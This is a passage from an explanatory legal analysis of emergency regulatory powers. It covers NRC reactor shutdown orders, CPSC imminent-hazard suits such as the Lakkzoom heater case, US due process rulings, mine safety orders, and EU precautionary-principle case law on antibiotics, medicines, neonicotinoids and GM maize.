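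An earthquake shakes a pipe in several directions at once. Suppose shaking in one direction loads the pipe with 10 units of force and shaking in another loads it with 8. The program added such loads with plus and minus signs, so it could combine +10 and −8 into a load of 2. But nobody knows in advance whether the loads in a real earthquake will cancel out or reinforce each other, so engineers either add the sizes, which gives 18, or take the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives about 12.8. A pipe built for a load of 2 might break under either. Where the signs matched, the program would have given 18, so some pipes were stronger than necessary, and nobody could tell which without redoing the calculations.

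The NRC had proof that the calculation was wrong, but it had not found a broken pipe, and no earthquake was expected. The companies had obtained their licences partly by showing that the pipes would survive an earthquake, and that part of the safety case (the documented argument that a plant is safe) no longer held. Some of the affected pipes would be needed to cool the reactor in an accident, so one earthquake might both cause a leak and disable the equipment for dealing with it.

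The threshold formula might not have supported the orders. Suppose an earthquake strong enough to break the pipes strikes a plant once in 1,000 years on average. The chance of one during a five-month closure is about 1 in 2,400. A closure costing $50 million would be worthwhile only if an accident would do more than $120 billion of harm, even assuming that every such earthquake caused an accident. These figures are invented, but a challenger might have used similar ones to argue for keeping the plants running while engineers rechecked the most important pipes first.

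The orders are easier to defend as enforcement of the licence terms. A company that could not show its pipes would survive an earthquake would not have received a licence, and after the discovery these companies were in much the same position. A regulator who lets a plant run on a safety case known to be wrong also gives the owner little reason to replace it quickly. But if reporting an error can close a plant for months, companies have a reason not to look for errors. The power to act at once against wilful violations partly offsets this, because it makes concealment risky too.

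The orders kept the plants shut until their owners repeated the calculations with a sound method and strengthened the supports where the results required it. NRC let the plants restart as the owners finished this work, beginning with Maine Yankee that May. In April it had told the owners of other plants to check for the same mistake.

### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. One of the plant's two usable reactors was running, and the other was already down for refuelling. About a week earlier, the NRC had received a report that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. It concluded that over at least five months operators, including supervisors, had at times slept or otherwise neglected their duties, especially on the night shift. It also concluded that plant managers knew or should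 have known.

Again, NRC cited no damage or accident in progress. A reactor can run for long periods with little intervention, and its automatic systems would respond to many faults even if everyone in the control room were asleep. But the safety case depended on alert operators to notice problems and handle whatever the automatic systems could not. NRC decided that it no longer had reasonable assurance that the operators would do so.

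Adequate evidence suits such a case well. Whether operators slept is a question about past conduct, like those police face when they seek a warrant, and witnesses can answer it within days. It is far harder to estimate how much the sleeping raised the chance of an accident. NRC treated the loss of assurance as sufficient, so it did not need that estimate. NRC could have let the plant run and replaced only the operators it knew had slept, but that would not have dealt with managers who had tolerated the practice.

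Restoring confidence took much longer than it had in 1979. Engineers can rerun a calculation and compare the result with a limit, but no similar test shows that a company's managers have changed. Philadelphia Electric replaced senior managers and retrained its staff, and the first reactor did not restart until spring 1989, two years after the order. A regulator that suspends an activity because it has lost confidence in the people running it should say early what evidence would restore that confidence. Otherwise the licensee cannot know what to prove, and a suspension based on preliminary evidence may last as long as one imposed as punishment.

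### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The NRC has been rewriting many of its rules under a 2025 executive order, but it has largely kept the test for immediate orders. In November 2025 it removed some procedural rules it considered redundant, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). It amended § 2.202 in March 2026, but the text as of July keeps the same grounds, standard and burdens of proof. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists the planned rules as of September 1, and none of their titles refers to enforcement orders.

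A larger change, to contested hearings on licence applications, took effect on December 3, 2026 (Gayed, *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, 2026). *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that NRC must now announce a target completion date for each of these hearings and aims to finish most within about a year. In its March proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), NRC expected enforcement cases to be only "minimally impacted". A company seeking a licence therefore gets a target date for the end of its hearing, but a company whose plant NRC has closed gets only the promise of an expeditious hearing under § 2.202.

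NRC may also have less evidence to act on. Morgan Lewis reports that the Commission has approved changes to its inspection programme that cut resources for safety inspections by about 38% and for security inspections by 50%. Before then, the number of serious enforcement actions of all kinds had barely changed, from 73 in 2024 to 71 in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom*. With fewer inspections, NRC will depend more on companies reporting their own errors and employees reporting their colleagues.

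## When a court must agree first and when a hearing can wait

The NRC can close a reactor first and defend the order afterwards, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) must go to court. Under section 12 of the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, it must ask a federal court to declare a product imminently hazardous. The U.S. Code defines such a product as one that presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury". The court can then grant any temporary or permanent relief needed to protect the public, including a recall, and can have the goods seized.

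Section 12 specifies no standard of proof. CPSC (2026) accepts that at trial the government would need a preponderance of the evidence, which is the default standard. As in the cable-car example, the government would have to prove to that standard that the risk exists, not that any one unit will hurt somebody.

### The Lakkzoom water heaters

On July 22, 2026, the Justice Department sued the Chinese manufacturer and the Chinese seller of Lakkzoom immersion heaters on CPSC's behalf. It was the first section 12 case since 1987, according to *A New Era in CPSC Enforcement*, a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). An immersion heater is an electric element that people put in a bath, bucket or pool to warm the water. The water normally carries the heat away, but if part of the heater is in the air, the element can get hot enough to set fire to its plastic caps.

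The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Declaratory and Ancillary Relief* (2026) cites at least 235 fire-related incidents since December 2022, which customers reported to the online marketplace that sold the heaters. About 98,000 heaters were sold, so there was roughly one report for every 420, and some fires probably went unreported. CPSC looked into several of the reports. One Minnesota couple heard an explosion and found fire shooting out of their hot tub, and a fireboat on a nearby lake helped hose down the trees.

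CPSC also ran tests that simulated how customers had used the heaters. It hung some above cheesecloth and stood others in plastic buckets with different amounts of water.

| Share of the heater under water | 1500W model | 2000W model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Flames after about 1 minute; cloth on fire within about 2½ minutes | Flames and burning cloth within 1¼ minutes |
| 25% | Flames through the side of the bucket in under 2 minutes | Flames through the side in under 5 minutes |
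| 45% | Flames through the side in under 5 minutes | No result reported |
| 62% and 83% | No result reported | No result reported |

Both models also failed a test based on UL 499, a voluntary industry standard, although the seller advertised the heaters as "UL listed". CPSC then tested other companies' heaters that shut off when they are out of water or too hot. None caught fire, and they cost about the same as the Lakkzoom heaters, which sold for $20 to $40.

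This last comparison may be the most useful evidence in the case. If buyers can get a safer heater for the same money, they lose almost nothing from a ban, and under the threshold formula even a small probability of serious injury would justify it. CPSC did not have to make the comparison, because the statute does not require it to weigh the costs and benefits of the relief before it sues, but the comparison helps show that the risk is unreasonable.

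The defendants could point out that the complaint describes melted baths, burnt clothing and a ruined hot tub, but no death or serious injury. They could add that the label told users to keep the heater completely under water, and that none of the test fires the government reports occurred with more than 45% of the heater submerged. But some customers said their heaters had caught fire while fully submerged, which the reported tests neither confirm nor rule out. The seller also promoted the heaters for up to three hours of continuous use, during which water evaporates and people leave the heater unattended. The label warned of "Burning when lack of water", which does not make the risk of a house fire clear.

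The government wants the court to declare the heaters imminently hazardous, stop their sale and import, and make the companies warn buyers and refund them in full. Although the complaint calls the hazard imminent, it requests only permanent relief, with no temporary order for the months before a judgment. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

Arnold & Porter doubt that a ruling would have much practical effect, because it is unclear whether either company has a presence in the United States. This is a serious problem for the refunds but matters less for stopping sales, because a section 12 order makes it illegal for anyone to sell or import the product, including companies against which the order is easier to enforce.

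### Hearings and public warnings

CPSC's second route covers a "substantial product hazard", which need not be imminent. Under *Substantial product hazards* in the U.S. Code, this can be a defect that creates a substantial risk of injury because of the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products or the severity of the risk. CPSC can order a recall itself, but only after offering a hearing, and the company can then challenge the order in court.

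The agency's case against Amazon shows how long this can take. CPSC wanted Amazon to take responsibility for more than 400,000 products that other companies had sold through its warehouses, including faulty carbon monoxide detectors and hair dryers without protection against electrocution. The agency ruled against Amazon in July 2024 and issued a final order in January 2025. A federal court upheld the order on November 24, 2026, after what CPSC describes as five years of work by its staff. Much of that time went to deciding whether Amazon was legally a "distributor", which is unrelated to how dangerous the products were. Amazon said it is committed to removing unsafe products from its site, according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026).

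CPSC can ask a court to halt sales while such a case continues. It needs "reason to believe" that the product is a substantial hazard, and each injunction lasts at most 30 days unless the court extends it.

Public warnings are much quicker. When the maker of another immersion heater, sold as HAIYEATBNB, did not answer requests for information or a recall, CPSC told people to stop using it, based on 29 reports that included at least 11 fires. A warning does not require anyone to stop selling the product or repay customers. In its warning about a third brand, Laboomkey, CPSC told owners to throw the heater away and said no remedy was available. CPSC (2026) also warned about the Lakkzoom heaters on the day of the lawsuit.

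Companies can challenge warnings too. A federal judge in Washington sent a dispute over weighted baby blankets back to the CPSC because the agency had not adequately explained its warning or its refusal to retract it, according to Law360's *CPSC Told To Explain Warning Against Weighted Baby Blankets*. An agency that issues a warning to avoid proving its case may therefore still have to justify the warning.

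### Why nobody used section 12 for 39 years

The 1987 case concerned all-terrain vehicles, which CPSC had linked to hundreds of deaths. The manufacturers settled and agreed to stop selling the three-wheeled models. *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, a legal analysis by the Congressional Research Service, offers two reasons why the agency rarely sues under section 12. An imminent hazard is harder to prove than a substantial one, and CPSC can get similar relief by proving a substantial one.

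Most companies also agree to a recall before CPSC needs either power. Car makers do the same, partly because they fear bad publicity and lawsuits from injured customers, according to the law review article *Product Recalls* (1984). CPSC therefore uses section 12 mainly against companies that ignore the agency, which are often the hardest to bring before an American court.

An early case may also have discouraged the agency. In 1977 CPSC used section 12 against manufacturers of aluminium house wiring that it considered a fire hazard. The case stalled over whether wiring inside a wall was a "consumer product". A company that gains from delay has good reason to raise such questions, and a court usually has to answer them before it can declare a hazard.

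Since 2008, however, CPSC has sometimes been able to act before the judge rules. Once it has notified the manufacturer, found the product imminently hazardous and filed a section 12 suit, it can, without a hearing, order companies to stop distributing the product. It must withdraw the order if the court later finds no imminent hazard. Neither the complaint nor CPSC's announcement mentions such an order against Lakkzoom. One possible reason is that the Commission lacked a quorum, which could have exposed a formal order to challenge.

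### When the Constitution lets a hearing wait

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking anyone's property without "due process of law". A business licence or a stock of goods can count as property, and due process usually requires some kind of hearing first. For more than a century, the Supreme Court has made an exception for urgent dangers.

In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors ordered a warehouse to hand over 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten, for destruction. When the company refused, the city blocked deliveries to the warehouse. The company argued that it should have a hearing first, and that food in cold storage could easily wait for one. The Court let the legislature decide whether a hearing had to come first. The owner could sue after the poultry was destroyed, and the officials would escape liability only if a jury agreed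 that it had been unfit to eat. That was a strong safeguard against careless orders, but it is weaker today because officials usually have immunity from such suits.

*Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) extended the exception to a product that nobody claimed was poisonous. Federal officials had seized eleven shipments of Nutrilite, a food supplement, because they had probable cause to believe that a booklet sold with it would mislead buyers. The company wanted a hearing on probable cause before any seizure. The Court held that a full trial afterwards was enough, even though the seizures might do damage that a win at trial could not repair.

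The modern test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits before getting a hearing. The Court weighed what he stood to lose, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government and the public. It ruled against him, partly because the decision to end his benefits rested mostly on doctors' written reports, which a hearing would do little to improve. By the same reasoning, an early hearing is more useful when an order depends on whether a witness is telling the truth.

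The Court applied these principles to emergency orders in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). A federal inspector who finds that a surface mine puts the public in imminent danger, or threatens significant and imminent environmental harm, must stop the work immediately. Mining companies pointed to orders that officials had later overturned. The Court replied that some mistakes occur under any system of regulation, and that the question was whether the procedure could deal with them fairly. It also thought the statute's definition of danger was specific enough to limit the inspectors. Under that definition, a threat of death or serious injury exists if a rational person would not expose themselves to the danger during the time needed to fix it.

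### What must follow the order

The companies in *Hodel* could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. James Mallen, an Iowa bank president, faced a longer wait. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, suspended him after a grand jury charged him with making false statements to it. The law gave him a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within another 60. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court accepted a possible wait of 90 days, largely because the grand jury, which was independent of the agency, had already examined the evidence and found probable cause.

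New York racing officials suspended the horse trainer John Barchi for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that officials could suspend him before a hearing because the drug test was fairly reliable. But it held that the law violated due process because it set no date for the hearing and allowed another 30 days for a decision, so Barchi could serve the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. A legislature that authorises short suspensions therefore has to set even shorter deadlines for reviewing them.

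The company also needs to know the evidence against it. In *Brock v. Roadway Express* (1987), the Labor Department had ordered a trucking company to temporarily take back a dismissed driver without showing it the evidence. The Court did not require a full hearing before the order took effect, but most of the justices thought the department should first have told the company the substance of the evidence and let it reply. The driver's return was not so urgent that officials lacked time to do this. Many product suspensions resemble this case more than the rotten poultry case, and a regulator that has spent months on an investigation can usually give the company a day or two to respond.

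Secret evidence complicates hearings. In 2012 the President ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should first have given Ralls the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but could withhold the classified evidence. If the decisive evidence is classified, this right may not help a company much unless the law also lets an independent judge or a security-cleared lawyer examine that evidence.

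### The mine inspector's order

Under section 107 of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, a single inspector can immediately halt work in an American mine. An inspector who finds an imminent danger must decide how much of the mine it affects and order everyone out of that area except those needed to fix it. An imminent danger is a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can correct it.

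Suppose an inspector measures methane close to its explosive range beside a running machine. A spark could kill the whole crew, and no judge could hear the case in time. The inspector orders everyone out of that section, and the company improves the ventilation. Work resumes once an inspector finds that the danger has gone, which may take an hour or several weeks.

The mining company can ask for a hearing before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an agency separate from the inspectors' department. The company must obey the order until the Commission decides, because the Act forbids both the Commission and the courts to grant temporary relief. A federal appeals court ruled in 1975, under an earlier version of the law, that judges should uphold an inspector's decision unless it was an abuse of discretion, because an inspector who waits for certainty may act too late. Later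 decisions, however, require inspectors to make a reasonable investigation of the facts available to them.

Giving one mine inspector so much power is tolerable mainly because each order covers only the dangerous area and ends when the danger does. The inspector has also usually seen the danger directly, while EPA had to infer DCPA's risk from rat studies and exposure models. A law that gave one official the same power over a product used nationwide, with no temporary relief, would allow equally fast action without these limits.

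### How courts review emergency orders

The reviewing body's test can matter as much as the original standard of proof.

| Order | First decision | Test on review | Relief before the final ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer product, section 12 | Federal court | An appeals court reviews the judge's ruling | The court can grant or refuse a temporary order |
| Car recall, as of 1984 | Agency, after a hearing | New trial, with the burden on the government | The company could wait for the trial |
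| Emergency pesticide suspension | EPA | Arbitrary and capricious | A court can stay the order |
| Immediate nuclear order | NRC | Adequate evidence, before NRC's own board | The board cannot suspend the order |
| Mine withdrawal | Inspector | Abuse of discretion | The Act forbids it |

In a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court listed the main faults that make a decision unlawful under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the usual test for federal agencies. An agency's decision fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is implausible. The agency in that case had dropped a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags because the belts might not work, without considering whether to require airbags alone. In *Love v. Thomas*, EPA made the same kind of mistake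 when it overlooked the growers' losses.

Judges normally consider only the evidence the agency had when it decided and the reasons it gave then. If a study published a month later proves the product dangerous, a court will not use it to uphold a badly explained order, though the agency can use it to issue a new one. A court can also uphold a well-reasoned order even if the product later turns out to be safe. The company's remedy is then to ask the agency to lift the order.

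Judges defer less to agencies on what a statute means. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), they must decide for themselves what words such as "imminent" cover, and cannot defer to an agency's reading just because the law is ambiguous. A manufacturer with a weak case on the science may therefore do better by arguing that the danger, even if real, falls outside the statute. If the evidence allows, an agency can reduce this risk by also explaining why its order would stand on a narrower reading.

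A new trial gives companies the most protection, but it can delay the recall of dangerous cars. According to *Product Recalls*, cases that went through both an agency hearing and a trial took 67 to 86 months. By then, most of the injuries had happened and many of the cars were off the road. Between 8% and 20.5% of owners responded to the recalls in those cases. In one case, over carburettors linked to 665 engine fires, General Motors argued that few more fires would occur, partly because the proceedings had taken so long. The court ordered the recall anyway, to avoid rewarding manufacturers for delay.

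### Stays

A company that sues can ask the court for a stay, which puts the order on hold while the case continues. Judges consider four factors: whether the company is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, how a stay would affect others, and where the public interest lies. The first depends on the probability that the order is unlawful, which is separate from the probability that the product is dangerous. An order based on strong science may still be unlawful because of a procedural flaw. Even then, the court can refuse the stay because of the danger, which it weighs under the last two factors.

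Courts usually do not treat lost sales as irreparable harm because they assume that money can be repaid. But a company that wins its case can seldom recover its losses from the government, so some judges treat those losses as irreparable. Others require proof that the order threatens the company's survival, which a small firm with one product can show far more easily than a large one.

A judge can also block only part of an order, as the trial judge in *Love* did for growers in the Northwest. Partial stays are especially useful when the evidence is strong for one group of users and weak for another, as it was with the vaccine Ixchiq.

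### How orders end

Some orders expire unless the government acts to keep them in force. A stop order at a surface mine lapses after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the site. CPSC must return to court at least every 30 days to renew an injunction in a substantial-hazard case. These rules make the agency gather evidence and defend its position while the company's losses grow. They can also end a justified order because an official missed a deadline, so the law should let the agency issue a new order if the danger remains.

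Other orders last until someone finds that the danger has gone. This works well for a methane leak, which an inspector can measure again in minutes. It works less well for a suspected chemical hazard, because the company may need years to show that its product is safe, and the agency has little reason to hurry without a fixed expiry date.

The restart cost in the glass factory example also affects how often an order should come up for renewal. If stopping and restarting a plant is expensive, a tribunal that reviews the order every month risks closing and reopening the plant over small changes in the evidence. The tribunal can avoid this by requiring clear new evidence before it reverses an order in either direction.

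### A judge first, or speed

Officials may suspend too readily after a public scandal or too rarely when the manufacturer has powerful friends, and an outside judge has less reason to err in either direction. Having to persuade a judge also exposes gaps in the evidence before the order does any damage. Going to court need not be slow, because in an emergency a federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side. The order normally lasts 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period without the other side's consent.

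Whether it is worth waiting for a judge's approval depends on how fast the harm accumulates and how many mistakes the judge would catch. Suppose a regulator wants to suspend 100 products, of which 60 are dangerous and each do $2 million of harm a week. The other 40 are safe, and suspending one costs $10 million. If a judge takes a week to decide each case, the delay costs $120 million. If the judge refuses 15 of the 40 mistaken requests and none of the justified ones, that saves $150 million, which is more than the delay costs. At two weeks per case, the delay costs $240 million, and it would be better to let the regulator act alone and review its orders afterwards. The case for letting the regulator act first would be stronger still if the judge also refused some justified requests.

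Waiting a week for a judge would have made little difference in the Lakkzoom case. Customers reported at least 137 fire-related incidents between September 2024 and the lawsuit, or about six a month, so another week would have meant one or two more. Most of the avoidable delay came before any judge was involved, because CPSC sued more than three and a half years after the first incidents it counted.

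The need for a judge does not fully explain why CPSC neglected its power for so long. EPA can suspend a pesticide without asking a court, yet it also went almost 40 years without issuing an emergency order. Mine inspectors routinely order withdrawals, but they can see the danger for themselves and do not have to assess a national market first. Removing the need for a judge would therefore not make a neglected power useful if the agency still needed years to prepare each case.

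A legislature can combine the two approaches by letting the agency halt a product on adequate evidence for, say, 14 days, with the order lapsing unless a judge extends it. CPSC's power to stop sales once it has sued comes close to this, but the statute sets no deadline for the court to confirm the order, so an order based on a preliminary decision could last as long as the lawsuit. Dangers that can kill within minutes instead require the power mine inspectors have, to issue orders that cover only the dangerous area and end as soon as it is safe.

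## European law: acting while the science is uncertain

In most of the American cases, the government had to show that a product was dangerous, though its evidence could be preliminary. European Union law often lets authorities restrict an approved product once they have good evidence to doubt its safety. This follows from the precautionary principle, under which authorities may take protective measures while scientists are still uncertain whether a risk exists or how large it is.

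The EU treaties mention the precautionary principle without defining it, so judges have had to work out what evidence it requires. Their main rulings on antibiotics, medicines and insecticides concerned ordinary decisions to withdraw or restrict a product. Only the two rulings on genetically modified maize concerned emergency bans, which require stronger evidence.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

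Farmers once added small amounts of the antibiotic virginiamycin to pig and poultry feed to make the animals grow faster. The worry was that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, whom doctors needed to treat with closely related drugs. Denmark banned virginiamycin in January 1998. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition examined the Danish evidence and saw no immediate risk to public health. A Danish experiment on live rats then suggested that resistance could pass between bacteria in the gut. Nobody had proved that the feed caused resistance in people, according to the Court of First Instance's press release, carried in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). In December 1998 the Council, made up of ministers from the member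 states, withdrew the authorisation of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics throughout the EU.

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, upheld the Council's ban on an animal feed additive. The Council could act without conclusive proof, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk. It needed a scientific assessment by experts, as thorough as the circumstances allowed, and the available data had to adequately support the existence of the risk. The Council could not insist on zero risk, because no experiment can prove that an additive will never do harm. It could reject its own committee's conclusion if it gave scientific reasons of comparable quality.

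The Council had no committee opinion on bacitracin zinc, another of the banned antibiotics. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), decided the same day, the court accepted this only as an exception.

The court left it to the political institutions to decide what probability of harm was too high for society to accept, and the Council did not have to express that threshold as a number. Judges look only for a "manifest error", so their review is about as deferential as the arbitrary-and-capricious test.

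### Doubts about an approved medicine

In 1995 Germany asked the EU's committee on medicines to review a group of appetite suppressants. Doctors suspected that the pills caused primary pulmonary hypertension, a usually fatal disease of the lung's blood vessels, and a large study confirmed the link. The pills reduced weight by 2 to 5 kilograms on average, and patients regained weight as soon as they stopped taking them. In 1996 the committee still judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, provided that doctors received better warnings.

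Three years later the committee reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. It now thought an obesity drug had to keep weight off long term. The European Commission, the EU's executive, said this reflected a new medical consensus, and in March 2000 it ordered member states to withdraw the pills.

In *Artegodan GmbH and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2002), the Court of First Instance ruled for the manufacturers. It held that authorities must suspend or withdraw a medicine when new data raise serious doubts about its safety or effectiveness and make the balance of benefits and risks unfavourable. They need "solid and convincing evidence", but it only has to raise reasonable doubts, and the scientific question can remain open. Strong evidence can support a modest claim of this kind, just as engineers could be 99% sure that a cable had more than a 5% chance of snapping.

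The Commission lost because it had no new data. A change in consensus was not enough unless it was based on new findings. The court allowed an exception where an authority acknowledges in detail that its earlier assessment was wrong.

This rule protects companies from regulators who simply change their minds, one of the worries about the suspension of the Ixchiq vaccine. It can also keep a bad medicine on sale if the first assessment was too generous. The exception mostly solves that problem, and requiring the authority to explain its mistake seems a fair condition, because the company and the court can then check the explanation.

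The EU's highest court upheld the result in *Commission v Artegodan & Ors* (2003) only because the Commission lacked the power to withdraw these nationally approved medicines. It did not rule on the evidence. Artegodan later sought damages. Salvatore (2017), in *An Illegitimate Decision to Withdraw Medicinal Products from the Market*, explains that the unlawful withdrawal did not by itself entitle the company to compensation, so a manufacturer may have to bear the cost of a mistaken order even after winning in court.

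The Court of First Instance also described precaution as a general principle covering health, safety and the environment in all the EU's activities, so the principle may influence how judges read newer laws such as the EU AI Act.

### Insecticides and bees

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that spread through a treated plant and into its pollen and nectar. In March 2012 two studies in *Science* concluded that ordinary levels of two of these chemicals could considerably affect the survival of honeybee and bumblebee colonies. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the Commission, at first called for more research. In January 2013 it found that several uses of three neonicotinoids posed a high acute risk to honeybees, from sources including dust that drifts when farmers sow treated maize seed and residue in the pollen and nectar of oilseed rape. EFSA also listed many gaps in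 the data, including on the long-term risk to colonies.

That May, the Commission banned most outdoor uses on about 100 crops and all use by amateurs. Bayer, which made two of the chemicals, lost its final appeal in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021).

The approval rules protected bee colonies rather than individual bees. Both sides accepted that the risk to individual bees was linked to the risk to colonies, but nobody knew how many bees a colony could lose before it was in danger. The Court of Justice held that the Commission did not have to establish this number before acting. Once the Commission had solid and convincing evidence that raised reasonable doubt about whether a chemical still met the approval criteria, the producer had to show that it did. The Commission could act without an exhaustive assessment and without waiting for studies already under way. It also needed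 no stronger evidence against an approved chemical than against a new one.

EFSA had assessed only treated seeds and granules, yet the Commission restricted spraying on leaves too. The lower court had allowed this only where the Commission could reasonably assume the risks were similar. The court rejected one of the Commission's theories about how the insecticide moves through a sprayed plant, because the studies on both sides were weak. It accepted the Commission's theory that some spray lands on the soil and the roots take it up.

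Bayer defended amateur use by citing a survey. It said the survey showed that about 80% of people read pesticide labels always or most of the time, but the figure was 66% in the copy it gave the court. The judges thought this left enough careless users to justify a ban, since the chemicals were highly toxic to bees and nobody inspects private gardens. The EPA had rejected a daily handling limit for DCPA for a similar reason.

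The court held that the Commission may review an approval at any time, even without new science. A Bayer spokesperson complained that the ruling gave the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (2021). That is a fair description of how a review can begin, but it fits the restrictions themselves less well because they rested on EFSA's finding of high acute risks.

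### Emergency bans on modified maize

MON 810 is a maize that Monsanto modified to produce a protein that kills certain caterpillars. The Commission authorised it in 1998. France suspended its use in December 2007 and banned planting the following February, after an advisory committee raised questions about its possible environmental effects.

EU law allows emergency measures against an authorised genetically modified crop if it is "evident" that the crop is "likely to constitute a serious risk" to health or the environment. In *Monsanto and Others* (2011), the Court of Justice interpreted this to mean a significant risk that clearly endangers health or the environment. A member state must establish the risk with new evidence based on reliable scientific data, assess it as completely as the circumstances permit, and show that the matter is urgent. France's highest administrative court then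 annulled the French government's emergency measures because the government had not shown a sufficiently serious risk.

Italy tried next, sending the Commission studies by two national research institutes in April 2013 and asking for an emergency ban. The Commission saw no urgent need but asked EFSA to examine the studies. Italy banned the maize in July, before EFSA had replied. In September EFSA reported that the studies contained no new scientific evidence to justify emergency measures.

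Giorgio Fidenato and two other farmers, whom Italy prosecuted for growing MON 810 maize, argued that the ban was illegal. In *Fidenato and Others* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a member state could not rely on the precautionary principle alone. In EU food law, the principle permits provisional measures when an assessment identifies a possibility of harm and the science remains uncertain. But that rule also covers products that have never gone through an authorisation procedure, whereas MON 810 had passed one, and the legislature had set a stricter test for products like it. The Advocate General, who advised the Court on the case, took the view that the emergency clause already expresses the precautionary principle for urgent cases (Court of Justice of the European Union press release, 2017). A country that cannot satisfy the clause therefore cannot rely on the principle instead.

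The procedure for reviewing the ban was weaker than the evidence test. Italy could keep and renew its ban until the EU made a decision. The Commission should have sought one within ten working days, but it never sent a draft decision to the responsible committee. In the meantime, only national courts could check the ban, so a measure with little evidence could last for years.

*Emergency Measures Against GMOs*, a legal commentary, interprets the *Fidenato* ruling as a sign that the EU wants to keep full control over modified crops. That may explain some of the strictness, because different national bans would divide the common market. But the emergency clause for pesticides binds the Commission itself with similar wording, under which it must be "clear" that a substance is likely to pose a serious risk.

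### Differences from the American tests

| Power | What the authority must show | How long the measure lasts |
|---|---|---|
| US emergency pesticide suspension | A substantial likelihood of serious harm within three or four months, after a rough balancing against lost benefits | 90 days, or longer if EPA begins cancellation |
| EU pesticide review | Solid evidence that raises reasonable doubt about whether the substance meets the approval criteria | Until the Commission changes it |
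| EU precautionary measure on food | A possible harm to health, with the science still uncertain | Provisionally, with a review within a reasonable time |
| EU emergency measure on a modified crop | Urgency, and a clear and serious risk shown by new, reliable data | For a national measure, until the EU decides |

The American test depends on how much harm the product will do during a particular period, while an EU pesticide review depends on whether the product still qualifies for approval. A chemical can therefore lose approved uses in the EU even if nobody expects serious harm this season. The burdens of proof are more alike, because in both systems the company has to persuade the decision-maker once the authority has produced evidence of a problem.

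Doubt is easier to establish than a clear and serious risk, which gives the Commission a reason to choose an ordinary review over its emergency power. Bayer accused it of using a review to take emergency measures. The court replied that the conditions for a review had been met and that EFSA had received more time than the law required. The restrictions came about 13 months after the Commission asked EFSA for advice. That delay may be acceptable for a gradual harm, but it would be far too long for a contaminated food.

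EU measures must also be proportionate. The authority must choose the least restrictive suitable measure, and the damage it causes must not be excessive in relation to its aim. Courts enforce these requirements lightly. In the neonicotinoid case, the Commission summarised an industry study of the economic effects in an internal note, where it admitted that it lacked a complete overview of the alternatives. The court found this sufficient, partly because member states could grant exemptions. By contrast, EPA lost *Love v. Thomas* over a similar gap in its knowledge.

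Food law requires precautionary measures to be provisional, and the Council's antibiotics ban included a date for re-examination. But a review need not favour the manufacturer. The Commission tightened the neonicotinoid restrictions in 2018, and since 2006 the EU has banned all antibiotics as growth promoters. A company that can no longer sell its product has less incentive to pay for research on it. This is another reason for an order to specify what evidence could justify lifting the order.

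### Sunstein's objection

The American law professor Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because it forbids every option. Suspending a product creates risks, and so does doing nothing. He thinks people overlook this because they focus on whichever danger is easiest to picture.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that another year's use of an insecticide will cause 200 deaths from cancer, and that suspending it will cause 30 deaths from malaria. Precaution could justify either suspending the insecticide to prevent cancer or keeping it in use to prevent malaria, so a regulator has to compare the two risks. Continued use would cause 20 deaths on average, fewer than the 30 from suspension, so suspension is worse.

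The appetite suppressants raised the same problem. Their manufacturers said the withdrawal left only two obesity drugs on the EU market, orlistat and sibutramine. By March 2002, before the court ruled, the authorities had begun a procedure to withdraw sibutramine on safety grounds.

The best reply is that European courts apply a weaker principle, which Sunstein largely accepts. Under it, uncertainty is not a sufficient reason to leave a product in use, but not every possible danger requires a suspension. *Pfizer* rules out measures based on conjecture, proportionality requires authorities to consider the harm a measure does, and the Commission's guidelines require them to examine the costs and benefits of both action and inaction. In *Artegodan* the court recognised that removing a medicine can harm patients by leaving them fewer treatments. Authorities can apply the same test to a product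 and its substitute, counting solid but incomplete evidence that the substitute is dangerous and ignoring speculation.

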